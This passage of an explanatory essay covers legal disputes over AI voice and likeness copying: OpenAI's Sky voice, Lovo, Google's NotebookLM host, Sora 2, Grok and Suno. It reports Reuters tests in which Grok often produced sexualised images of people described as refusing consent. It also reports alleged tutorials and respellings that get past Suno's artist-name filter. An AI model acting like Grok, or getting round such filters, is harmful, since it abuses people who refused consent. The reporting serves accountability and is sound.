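Two days later The Washington Post published the investigation that The Spokesman-Review reprinted. Its reporters saw the casting flyer, which asked for nonunion actors with warm, engaging and charismatic voices who sounded between 25 and 45. It did not ask for anyone like Johansson. The reporters also listened to short recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The actress, who stayed anonymous, said people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. Joanne Jang, who led work on how OpenAI's models behave, told the Post that Mira Murati, then the chief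 technology officer, made the final choice of voices, and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting.

Both sides agree that Altman asked Johansson, that she declined, that he asked again just before the demonstration, and that OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice within a week of it. They disagree about what he offered. Johansson understood that she would voice the system, while OpenAI says she would have been a sixth voice beside Sky and the others. They also disagree about whether anyone at OpenAI wanted Sky to sound like her, and about whether OpenAI withdrew the voice out of respect or because of her lawyers.

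The Post's report makes it hard to maintain that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice or looked for an imitator after she turned it down. It is less clear why OpenAI's staff preferred this actress to the others. They could have picked her from a handful of samples because her voice reminded them of a film they liked, without anyone telling her to imitate Johansson. Jang's account is evidence against that possibility, but she was describing her own project.

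#### What people inferred about OpenAI

Many commentators reached their view of OpenAI before the casting records came out. Charlie Warzel argued in *The Atlantic* on 21 May that the episode was a small version of the bargain AI companies offer everyone, in which the technology arrives whether people like it or not. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed Johansson's demand for transparency. OpenAI's defenders pointed to the dates and to the interests of the other actress, who had done honest work in her own voice and lost her place in the product because she sounded like a more famous woman.

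I think the dates answer the charge of imitation fairly well and Warzel's broader charge hardly at all.

OpenAI did not violate Scarlett Johansson's refusal by asking her a second time. But it knew it wanted her voice, and it put a similar one at the centre of its biggest demonstration of the year without telling her about the similarity.

#### Sky and the law on sound-alikes

Johansson would have gained little from California's statute, because Sky uses another woman's voice, and Bette Midler's claim under section 3344 failed for the same reason. The rule in *Midler* fits better, because Johansson's voice is widely known, many people find it distinctive, and OpenAI used Sky to promote a product. But Johansson would also have to prove deliberate imitation. Ford's agency hired its imitator after Midler turned down its offer, whereas OpenAI hired and recorded its actress before asking Johansson.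 A jury would therefore have to believe that OpenAI wanted the resemblance months before it made Johansson an offer.

Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer whom the Post consulted, thought that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson would count against the company. The approaches show that he valued her voice, but they are equally consistent with his wanting her actual voice because Sky's was not hers. The post is more awkward for OpenAI because of *White v. Samsung*, in which the court let Vanna White sue over a robot that merely called her to mind. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI used Johansson's identity on 13 May by pairing a similar voice with the title of her film, even if it had cast Sky innocently. Altman could answer that he meant only the idea of a computer people can talk to. No court has ruled on either argument.

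Johansson's refusal was unusually clear because it came from a named person, through her agent, to the chief executive. OpenAI appears to have honoured it narrowly, since there is no evidence that it used her recordings. If she was also refusing to let the product sound like her, OpenAI went against that for almost eight months, although nobody has shown that it understood her to mean this. A week of public comparisons and two letters from lawyers changed its course. OpenAI paused the voice before her public statement but after the letters, so the pause is weak evidence that it respected her refusal.

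### Lehrman and Sage against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, a couple who work as voice actors in New York, took small jobs through Fiverr, a freelancing website. By their account, an anonymous client paid Sage $400 in 2019 to read radio advertisement scripts, which the client said were tests for internal use only. In 2020 another client paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and told him they were for academic research. In 2023 the couple were listening to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes when its host interviewed a chatbot that answered in what they recognised as Lehrman's voice.

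They traced it to Lovo, a California company that sells synthetic voices. They say Lovo's people were behind both Fiverr accounts, and that the company was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". They sued in a federal court in Manhattan in May 2024. Lovo asked Judge Paul Oetken to dismiss the whole case, arguing among other things that New York's statute did not cover synthetic voices. In July 2025 he let part of it go ahead.

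| Claim | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Goes ahead | The statute can cover an AI copy of a living person's voice |
| New York's consumer protection laws | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly misled customers into thinking it had the right to license the voices |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The Fiverr messages could form an agreement that limited the use |
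| Copyright: use of the original recordings | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly used them beyond what the actors had permitted |
| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed | The actors had not explained adequately how training infringed their rights |
| Copyright: the synthetic voices | Dismissed | Imitating a voice does not copy a recording |
| Lanham Act (federal trademark law) | Dismissed | The voices did not work as a brand that told customers whom they were dealing with |

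The copyright claim over the synthetic voices failed because copyright law lets anyone imitate a recording, which is also why Midler had no copyright claim. According to *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Oetken held that copyright does not extend to "this kind of imperfect mimicry", however advanced the technology. In his view, the actors were in effect asking for copyright in their voices themselves.

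The claim under the Civil Rights Law matters most for ordinary people, because the New York statute does not require a voice to be widely known. *Midler* does, and neither Lehrman nor Sage is famous, so both would struggle under it. Oetken's reading also gives one answer to whether a clone that speaks new sentences counts as the person's own voice, which the Californian cases left open. He ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the actors still had to prove who the clients were and what Lovo did with the files.

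The actors say they had the terms in writing. If they can prove it, Lovo will find it hard to say that it did not know the limits of their permission, because its own people would have written them. In the Sky case, by contrast, OpenAI had to guess what a polite refusal covered. Lovo reportedly took the two voices down after the couple's lawyers complained.

### David Greene and Google's podcast host

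Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, the flagship news programme of the American public broadcaster NPR, for eight years. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM, its tool for working with uploaded documents, that turns them into a conversation between two AI podcast hosts, a man and a woman. That autumn friends and colleagues began writing to ask Greene whether he had given permission for the man's voice. He told his old programme, in NPR's *Former 'Morning Edition' host accuses Google of stealing his voice* (2026), that he recognised the sound, and that the host's little phrases, emphasis and way of putting a question together also seemed to be his.

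Greene sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026. In his *Complaint* (Greene, 2026), he says Google never approached him about using his voice and he never agreed to it. He accuses Google of training its voice model on his broadcasts, and adds that "regardless of the precise technical means used" it deliberately made the podcast host sound like him. The second allegation matters because, if Google did not use his recordings, his statutory claim is weak, as Midler's was, but his common-law claim needs only a deliberate imitation. Greene wants damages for every podcast that users have generated. At the statute's minimum of $750 each, a million podcasts would come to $750 million, though a court might well treat the whole product as a single use.

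Google calls the claim baseless. It told NPR, which it supports financially, that it had hired a professional actor and based the male voice on his.

Both accounts could be partly true. Developers commonly train a speech model on many speakers and then tune it to one hired actor. Google's statement in effect identifies the actor as the person the finished voice is based on, but it does not settle whether Greene's broadcasts were in the general training data. Greene overstates the link when he argues that the product could not have produced his voice unless his voice was in the training data. Models can copy a voice from a three-second clip, as Kim and colleagues described, and an actor who happens to sound like Greene would produce the same result without any copying.

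#### The fight over which court

When Google moved the case to federal court on 2 March, it argued in its notice (Google, 2026) that all four of Greene's claims were really about copying sound recordings, an area where the Copyright Act displaces state law. If the court had agreed, most of the case could have ended. Greene would have lost his state claims over the resemblance and had nothing in federal law to replace them, because copyright does not protect a voice, as Lehrman and Sage had already learned.

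Judge Charles Breyer sent Greene's case against Google back to state court on 23 July. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) distinguishes what goes into NotebookLM from what comes out of it. Greene's claims rested on the output, a voice substantially similar to his, and copyright does not cover a voice. Copying was at most the means by which Google had allegedly taken it. Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer replied that the rule concerns imitation of a voice in general and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

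That sentence will be useful to other plaintiffs, but the order is narrower than the sentence suggests. Federal judges resolve doubts about their jurisdiction in favour of sending a case back to state court, and Breyer did not consider Google's separate argument that Greene had no valid claim even under state law. He also noted that copyright law would displace a complaint about the copying itself. Greene therefore returned to state court by basing his claim on the output, while still asking for an order to delete data obtained from him, which concerns the input.

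Google lost again in October, when a California judge overruled its demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not entitle the plaintiff to anything (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The case can proceed, but nobody has yet found that Google copied Greene's voice.

Greene had not refused anything when Google released the voice, and his complaint does not describe any request to stop before he sued. But it does show that Google could have learned of the resemblance in October 2024, when a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, remarked on it. The voice was still the default when Greene filed his complaint fifteen months later. Google says the voice is an actor's natural voice, and if so, it had little reason to withdraw it because it reminded listeners of someone else. But if Google copied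 Greene's voice, as he alleges, it kept selling the copy after the resemblance had been pointed out publicly.

#### The narrators' suits

Google and Meta also face lawsuits from book narrators and others, who allege that the companies used their voices without permission to develop AI systems or other voice technology. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported on 4 August that the companies had asked federal judges to dismiss the cases. Breyer's reasoning may help these plaintiffs less than it helped Greene, because a narrator whose voice was used to train a model but cannot be heard in its output has no resemblance to complain of. Her case looks much more like one about copying.

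### Proving that a voice is a copy

Listeners' impressions, the evidence people usually cite first, are less reliable than they seem. Some users thought NotebookLM's host sounded like Greene, while others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), named the former technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. Greene's complaint cites a travel-industry website's review as an example of people comparing the host to him, but the quoted passage mentions only the flow of "your typical NPR explainer", a manner common across his profession. NotebookLM also writes its hosts' lines, including the hesitations, so some of the phrasing Greene recognised as his own may come from the script rather than the voice.

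Listeners are also suggestible. Anyone who heard Sky after reading Altman's post already had Johansson in mind. A fairer test would use people who had not heard of the dispute. They would listen to unlabelled clips of Sky, Johansson, the hired actor and several similar speakers, then say which clips came from the same person.

#### What Greene's forensic test measured

Greene turned to a company that searches the internet for deepfakes. It used four speaker-recognition models, which reduce a recording to a long list of numbers describing the voice. Such models usually compare two recordings by calculating the cosine of the angle between their lists. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have a length of 5, so they score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

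Greene's recordings scored between 0.53 and 0.61 against NotebookLM's male host. The company also compared the host with other NPR voices to check whether the resemblance was just NPR's house style. The highest of those scores was 0.35, for A Martínez, and most of the others were below 0.2. These scores are evidence that the host sounds more like Greene than like his former colleagues.

But the company went further. It reported the scores as "a confidence of 53-60%" that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice, and its chief executive declared himself confident of it. A cosine is not a probability. How high a score has to be before it suggests a single speaker depends on the model and on the recordings, and developers set the threshold by testing pairs whose identity they know. SpeechBrain, one of the four models, comes with a default threshold of 0.25. Greene's score passes it easily,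 but so would the 0.34 that the company got when it compared Greene with Martínez, who are certainly two people. (The company did not state which model produced that figure.)

Even a high score could not show how the resemblance arose, because a model trained on Greene's voice, a model given a short clip of him, and an actor who sounds like him could all produce the same score.

Greene's voice was tested after friends told him that he sounded like the host. The friends and the software were responding to the same resemblance, so the software's match adds less than an independent witness would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 American men have many hours of broadcasts online, and that a test wrongly matches one unrelated man in 500 to the host. Twenty of them would match even if Google had copied none of them. The company that tested Greene's voice did not test Laporte or the hosts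 of *Armchair Expert*.

In a May 2024 study for National Public Radio, a laboratory at Arizona State University compared OpenAI's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 percent of theirs, but the wider comparison also showed that about a dozen actresses were as close or closer. Some of the models used in the study often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI copied either of them.

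#### Which records would settle it

Company records could settle most of this. The hired actor's contract and raw session recordings would show whether a finished voice sounds like the person the company says it hired. The Post heard similar recordings for Sky, and they helped OpenAI more than any of the company's statements did. The obvious next step would be to run Greene's forensic test on Google's actor. If the actor scored 0.9 against the AI host where Greene scored 0.6, few people would still believe that the host was built from Greene alone.

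Even that would not show whether the company wanted a likeness. A court would need the casting brief, the studio directions, any reference clips the developers used, and their messages explaining why they preferred one candidate. Messages sent after the release matter too, because they could show whether the company knew about the resemblance when it kept the voice.

The remaining question is whether a person's recordings went into the model at all, which the list of training files would show. The list should cover the general training data as well as the recordings used to tune the particular voice. In *The Sound of a Lawsuit*, the lawyers Hervey and Buckley (2026) discuss Greene's case and expect Google's training data and its "knowing use" of his voice to be decisive.

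Outsiders seldom get any of these records without a lawsuit. Johansson's lawyers asked OpenAI exactly how it made Sky, and the public learned about the process from an OpenAI blog post and documents shown to a newspaper. OpenAI withheld the actors' names to protect their privacy, which is a fair reason not to publish them, but it could still show them to a judge under seal. Since the October ruling, Greene has been able to demand Google's files and question the actor Google says it hired.

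## What happened when AI tools let users copy people who had not agreed?

OpenAI chose Sky's voice, and Google chose the voice of NotebookLM's host. Other AI products leave that choice to customers, and some customers ask for a copy of a real person who never agreed to it. The company can then argue that the customer made the copy. Three products have tested that argument since autumn 2025: OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, xAI's chatbot Grok and the music generator Suno.

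### The defence that the user did it

In November 2026, Suno asked a judge to dismiss a suit by musicians, arguing among other things that a prompt is the user's act and not Suno's, the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker reported in *Your voice is not a genre* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had made a similar argument that January, writing that Grok makes images only when users ask for them.

American copyright law gives the argument some support. Cablevision, a cable television company, let customers at home record programmes on machines in the company's own building. Studios and broadcasters sued, and in 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copy. The judges distinguished a machine that automatically obeys a customer's command from an employee who makes a copy at a customer's request.

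An AI generator carries out requests automatically, as a photocopier does, but a photocopier's customer brings the page to be copied. Suppose a customer uploads a clip of Ilse Brandt to Corvid's assistant and asks for a copy of her voice. He has supplied the voice, so Corvid has supplied only the means of copying it. If he types only her name and hears her voice, everything that makes it hers came from Corvid's model, and the photocopier defence is much weaker.

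A company's defense that its users did the copying is weaker if the company invited them to copy. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that companies that promote a product for infringing copyright are liable when their users infringe. *Grokster* is a copyright case, so courts don't have to apply it to voices and faces.

A win for Corvid on this point would also not settle whether it respected anyone's refusal. Corvid might owe Brandt nothing for a clone that a customer made, yet know that she objects and be able to block the clone in an afternoon.

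### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only app for making and sharing short videos. Living people had to opt in by recording themselves and choosing who else could put them in videos. Before the launch, OpenAI told studios that their copyrighted characters could appear unless the studios opted out. OpenAI also allowed videos of historical figures, which left the dead without protection.

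#### Bryan Cranston

Users of OpenAI's Sora app generated videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, although he had not opted in to the use of his likeness, TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, he and the union published a joint statement with OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association.

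The union said OpenAI apologised. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*, the company called the videos "unintentional generations", strengthened its filters and promised to handle complaints quickly. The signatories also backed the NO FAKES Act. Cranston thanked OpenAI for its policy and for improving the filters.

OpenAI did not blame its users, which would have been difficult because its own policy was that the tool should refuse such requests. The likeness probably came from OpenAI's model too, because a written description is not enough to reproduce Cranston's face. The model must have learned it, most likely from footage in its training data.

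Under OpenAI's opt-in rule, Cranston did not have to refuse beforehand, but OpenAI released a product that did not reliably enforce the rule. The joint statement came about three weeks after the launch. OpenAI acted without a lawsuit, which counts in its favour. But the people complaining represented much of Hollywood, and a company that sells a video generator has good reason to want their goodwill.

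It is harder to say how OpenAI would have treated an unknown actor. A model can draw a star from a name, but it would probably fail with somebody who appeared in two episodes of a soap opera, so famous people are easier to copy, though their fame also helps them complain. Even they cannot find every video. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, called that unfeasible for rights holders in MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, which is a good argument for blocking copies before they are made.

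#### Characters

OpenAI made concessions faster on characters. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced that the characters' owners would get more control, closer to the opt-in rule for people. Users had already made videos of characters, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, complained that infringing videos had proliferated and said OpenAI was responsible for preventing them. By late October, OpenAI had promised to block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and take down existing videos that broke the new policy.

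The studios were in a stronger legal position than Cranston because copyright already gave them an opt-in rule, which OpenAI had asked them to do without at launch. The Decoder criticised OpenAI for putting launch hype ahead of safeguards and adding limits only after a backlash. It compared the episode to the flood of images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli after OpenAI released an earlier image model. The dates support this criticism for characters, but less clearly for Cranston, because the rule that protected him was in force from the first day.

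#### The dead

Sora's users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. changed his "I Have a Dream" speech and the children's television host Fred Rogers welcomed the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. King's estate complained of disrespectful depictions, and in mid-October OpenAI agreed to take those down and paused new videos of him. In a joint announcement with the estate, OpenAI wrote that there are strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use a public figure's likeness. Representatives of other dead people could ask for the same treatment.

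OpenAI let users depict living people only if those people had opted in, but let them depict the dead unless the family opted out. An opt-out works best for organised families, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s has been organised for decades. In 1982, in a case over plastic busts of him, his widow and the King Center persuaded Georgia's Supreme Court that the right of publicity survives death. OpenAI had chosen to allow depictions of the dead when it launched, and it changed course because of a complaint from King's estate, which has a long record of going to court.

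Before he died in 2014, the comedian Robin Williams signed a deed restricting the exploitation of his likeness for 25 years after his death. Sora users still made videos of him talking on a park bench and in other places. It is unclear whether a fan's unpaid video counts as exploitation, although OpenAI's business is commercial. His daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending her the videos, which she called "horrible slop". People who hold users responsible for what they prompt would say she was right to address the fans who made them.

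King is a figure in American history, so people outside his family also have reasons to depict him. A family veto blocks a teacher who wants to stage a speech that nobody filmed, as well as a user who wants to make him look foolish. The NO FAKES Act includes exceptions for documentaries and satire, which are meant to separate these kinds of use. OpenAI paused all depictions of King, and a blanket pause is easier to run than a filter that can recognise satire.

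In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, less than six months after the launch. The closure removed the easiest way to check whether the stronger filters worked.

### Grok

At the turn of 2026, users of Musk's social network X used the chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women, and of some children, without their consent. After an international outcry, X announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer generate sexualised images in public posts on X, and that further limits would apply in places where such content is illegal. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok and found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when told the subjects did not consent (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* covers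 the tests at length.

The reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to alter the pictures to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In their invented scenarios, the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented, and sometimes was shy or had suffered abuse.

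In the first round, on 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporter had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade them. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images in 29 of 43 attempts.

The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. The drop could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in ten if nothing had changed and the attempts were independent.

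Grok answered that the request was inappropriate in only seven of the remaining attempts. Others ended with no response, a generic error message or pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. The reporters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images.

#### What the test can show

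The reporters used pictures of themselves, so the refusals they described to Grok were invented. An invented refusal works as well as a real one for testing how Grok responds when a user reports someone else's refusal. The test does not measure how often ordinary users make such requests. Reuters also reported no comparison with the same requests without the warnings, so the test does not show whether the warnings made Grok less likely to comply. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not extend to those.

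The reporters' tests are still strong evidence for the narrower claim that Grok often went ahead even when told explicitly that the person had not consented. AI systems did better with recorded refusals in Ren's small pilot, perhaps because Ren gave them a rule requiring authorisation and the reporters gave Grok no such rule.

The argument that users are responsible is strongest here, since the user supplies the photograph and, in these scenarios, states a cruel purpose. But the prompt also included the person's refusal, so xAI's system had that information before it produced anything. The three rivals' systems declined, which makes it hard to argue that xAI's was technically unable to.

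xAI's staff had notice too. The outcry came before the first round, and the second began five days after Reuters first asked the company for comment. X and xAI did not answer the detailed questions. xAI repeatedly sent the same reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

#### Regulators

Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines, who had blocked Grok, lifted the blocks after X announced its limits. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the limits but kept its investigation of X open, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The British and Irish data protection authorities began inquiries in February. In March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing such images of people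 in the Netherlands without their permission, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it did not comply.

Both the user and the company can be held responsible. In Britain, the lawyer James Broomhall told Reuters, users who create these images can face prosecution, and a company that fails to police its tools could face large fines under the Online Safety Act. American federal law focuses more on the user. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The bikini pictures that Reuters obtained could well fall outside it.

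X limited Grok only after the outcry and the government blocks, and it started with public posts, where everyone could see the images. Of the three companies, xAI has shown the least evidence of deferring to the people depicted.

### Suno

Suno turns a written description into a finished song with vocals. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriters Jason Isbell, David Lowery and Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued it in federal court in Massachusetts on behalf of themselves and other musicians. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois statute that requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as voiceprints. Record companies had already sued Suno over copyright, but this complaint makes no copyright claim.

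#### The theory

The musicians allege that Suno copied nearly all the music on the internet and trained its model on it. They say that in training, Suno paired each musician's name with recordings that carry that musician's vocal and instrumental traits, so the model learned to connect the two. According to the complaint, which calls the name a "retrieval key", a user who types it gets back a song, a description and a picture that evoke the musician.

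The plaintiffs developed this theory with the defence in mind that users are responsible for what they generate. They argue that Suno did wrong when it built the capability and began to sell it, before any customer typed anything. They offer the songs their lawyers generated only to show what was already in the model.

The lawyers entered "Guy Forsyth" and received a blues-rock song with a male singer, which Suno titled "Guy Forsyth". Calle's name produced Latin jazz with a saxophone. The name of The Chicks, a country group, produced country-pop with a prominent fiddle and layered female harmonies. The lawyers saved the synthetic voice from that song with another Suno feature and had it sing a Ford advertising jingle, a reference to Ford's agency hiring a singer to imitate Bette Midler after she refused to sing in a commercial.

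Suno filters artists' names from prompts. It used to reject prompts containing them with an error message, and later began to replace the names with lists of similar styles. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Suno say that the filter misses many names and that small spelling changes get others past it. They also allege that marketers whom Suno pays have published tutorials on getting around the filter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*. If they can prove that, Suno will look less like Cablevision, which a court held was not directly liable for copies its customers made, and more like Grokster, which the Supreme Court said could be liable for encouraging its users to infringe copyright.

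#### Suno's reply

Suno says it deliberately does not use artists' names as a category of training data. In its 3 November motion to dismiss the Isbell likeness suit, the company compared a name in a prompt to a producer in a studio asking for more of a "Jason Isbell vibe" (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The software turns names into genres, so "Duran Duran" becomes new wave, synth-pop and pop rock. Suno argued that the First Amendment protects the use of names as shorthand for a sound. It added that Congress chose not to protect musical style, and that state publicity law must not create that protection instead.

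Frito-Lay also tried to separate voice from style in *Waits*, and lost because the jury found that its singer had imitated the voice itself. The distinction still holds, and much of the plaintiffs' evidence shows similarity only in style. Anyone asked for music like Calle's would use Latin jazz and a saxophone. An instrumentalist who claims that his playing style identifies him comes closer to claiming a genre than Midler did with her voice.

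Suno's filter also proves less than the plaintiffs suggest. They argue that replacing Taylor Swift's name with "Country Pop" shows that the system knows who she is. But any filter has to recognise a name to act on it, and a simple list of names and genres, kept separate from the music model, would be enough to make the swap.

The best examples involve voices. Given a respelling of Tom Waits's name, Suno's version 5.5 produced a song whose singer reportedly evokes his gravelly voice. An earlier version described the vocals on such a song as "half-sung, half-growled". Even these imitations might come from text, since a language model that writes descriptions and lyrics could have learned from text that Waits growls and prompted the music model for a growl.

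A controlled test could distinguish between the explanations by generating a few hundred songs from a singer's name and as many from the genre labels that Suno substitutes for it. A speaker-recognition model would then compare both sets with the singer's recordings. If the songs generated from the name were no closer to the singer's voice than those generated from the labels, Suno's account would look right. The lawyers' examples cannot settle this because the lawyers chose which ones to present.

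#### The amended complaint and the judge's order

On 24 November, sixteen more musicians and estates joined the suit, including The Chicks and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) explains that so many were added because Suno had argued that the original four plaintiffs could not sue on behalf of the dead or under the laws of states where they did not live. The new plaintiffs come from ten more states and include two estates.

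The amended complaint also challenges Suno's version 6, which the company released in September and says it built from scratch on music licensed from Warner Music and others. The musicians argue that a label's licence covers recordings, not the performer's identity, and the Beijing court took the same view of Yin's audiobooks. They also allege that version 6 still accepts their names. Entering "Willie Colón" reportedly produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics, including the accent mark.

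The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". An amended complaint replaces the original, so Suno's motion was aimed at a complaint that was no longer in effect. The judge did not rule on the First Amendment, on style or on whether a prompt is the user's act or Suno's. Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint, as The Tokyo Ticker points out. Houghton reads too much into the order by treating it as the judge keeping the case alive and warning that name-based prompting is becoming a major liability. The October ruling against Google in Greene's case went further, because that judge had considered the claims themselves.

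Most of these musicians appear to have expressed their refusal by suing. Others whose names worked as prompts, including Waits and the composer Maria Schneider, had publicly objected to such uses for years. Schneider also co-founded a group that campaigns on musicians' behalf. Suno can hardly claim it did not know that artists object, since it built a filter for their names. In a case that involved its own advertising rather than a user's prompt, Suno withdrew an advertisement featuring Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it.

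#### The Presley estate

Elvis Presley Enterprises and other holders of rights in Presley's name and music sued Suno in a California federal court on 6 November, alleging copyright infringement and violations of Tennessee's ELVIS Act and common-law right of publicity. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that they submitted almost 50 recordings in which, they say, Presley's voice is "readily identifiable". Together with a group of song owners, they allege infringement of 859 works. They want damages, an injunction, the destruction of unauthorised copies and a full record of the training data.

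Suno repeated that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and said outside firms help it screen the audio and lyrics users upload (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

The estate has a stronger case than Isbell. He argues that his identity is somewhere inside the model, whereas the Presley plaintiffs have songs that a jury can hear, as Vermeer (2026) observes in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*. Jurors also know what Presley sounded like, which is not true of most session players.

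The users' role still matters. The ELVIS Act's rule on cloning software hardly fits a general song generator, so the estate would have a stronger claim under the rule against knowingly publishing a voice without permission. Suno could argue that its users publish the songs when they share them. The plaintiffs could answer that Suno generates the songs on its own servers and hosts the pages where others hear them. Much would then depend on what the users had typed. If a user requested 1950s rockabilly without asking for Presley and the song came back in his voice, that would weaken Suno's defense.

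### What the companies could have blocked beforehand

All three companies ran some kind of filter, and each could have put a stricter check in front of its product.

| Product | What the user supplies | An earlier check | Its cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, living people | A name or a description | Compare faces in the finished video with those of public figures | Misses obscure people and may block lookalikes |
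| Sora 2, the dead | A name or a description | Exclude the recently dead until an estate agrees | Blocks some satire and history |
| Grok | A photograph, sometimes with a statement that the subject objects | Decline to sexualise any photograph of a real person | Turns away people who edit their own pictures |
| Suno | A name or a description | Reject names, and compare finished vocals with protected voices | Blocks innocent songs when it errs |

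xAI had the easiest task. It did not need to identify anybody, because a system that declines to put any photographed stranger in a bikini protects celebrities and schoolteachers alike. The only people who lose are those who want such pictures of themselves.

OpenAI had the harder task of recognising faces, but the list of living stars is finite and the company had already decided that they were off limits. It chose to allow copies of dead people, although no technical problem prevented it from blocking them.

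Suno's problem is the hardest. Some artists have names like Common, Prince and Kiss, so a filter on names would block words that many legitimate songs use. It would also miss users who describe a voice without naming the singer. Checking the finished vocals would avoid both problems, but the check would have to be extremely accurate. If Suno compared every song with 10,000 singers and wanted to block only about one innocent song in a hundred, the check could produce no more than one false match per million comparisons.

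A short list of the most imitated voices, including Presley's, would be far more practical. Less famous singers would first have to give voice samples to a company that many of them are suing for taking their voices.

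## How can people keep their work and personal data out of AI training?

The filters that OpenAI, xAI and Suno built limit what users can generate, but they don't help people who object to the training itself. Laws on voice and likeness rarely help those people either.

People can refuse training in other ways, but the effect depends on where the company trains and what the person owns. In the European Union, authors and photographers can reserve their copyright, and anyone can object to the use of their personal data. British copyright law requires a company to ask first, but only for copying done in Britain. In the United States, the copyright owner has to sue, and an earlier refusal counts for little in the lawsuit. People anywhere can use whatever settings a company offers.

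### Reserving copyright in the European Union

To train a model on a book or a photograph, a company has to copy it, and copying normally needs the copyright owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Article 3 lets universities, museums and other research bodies mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works, for profit or not, if they have lawful access and the owner has not "expressly reserved" that use. For material online, the owner has to make the reservation in a machine-readable way.

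Until Ilse Brandt, the invented narrator, reserves her rights, Corvid may copy the samples on her website for training without asking or paying her. Once she does, Article 4 no longer covers this copying, and Corvid needs a licence. Nobody checks this on her behalf, so she has to discover the copying, prove it and sue.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and obeying copyright holders' reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". According to the Act's preamble, this applies even to models trained outside the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break this rule up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money would not go to the copyright holder.

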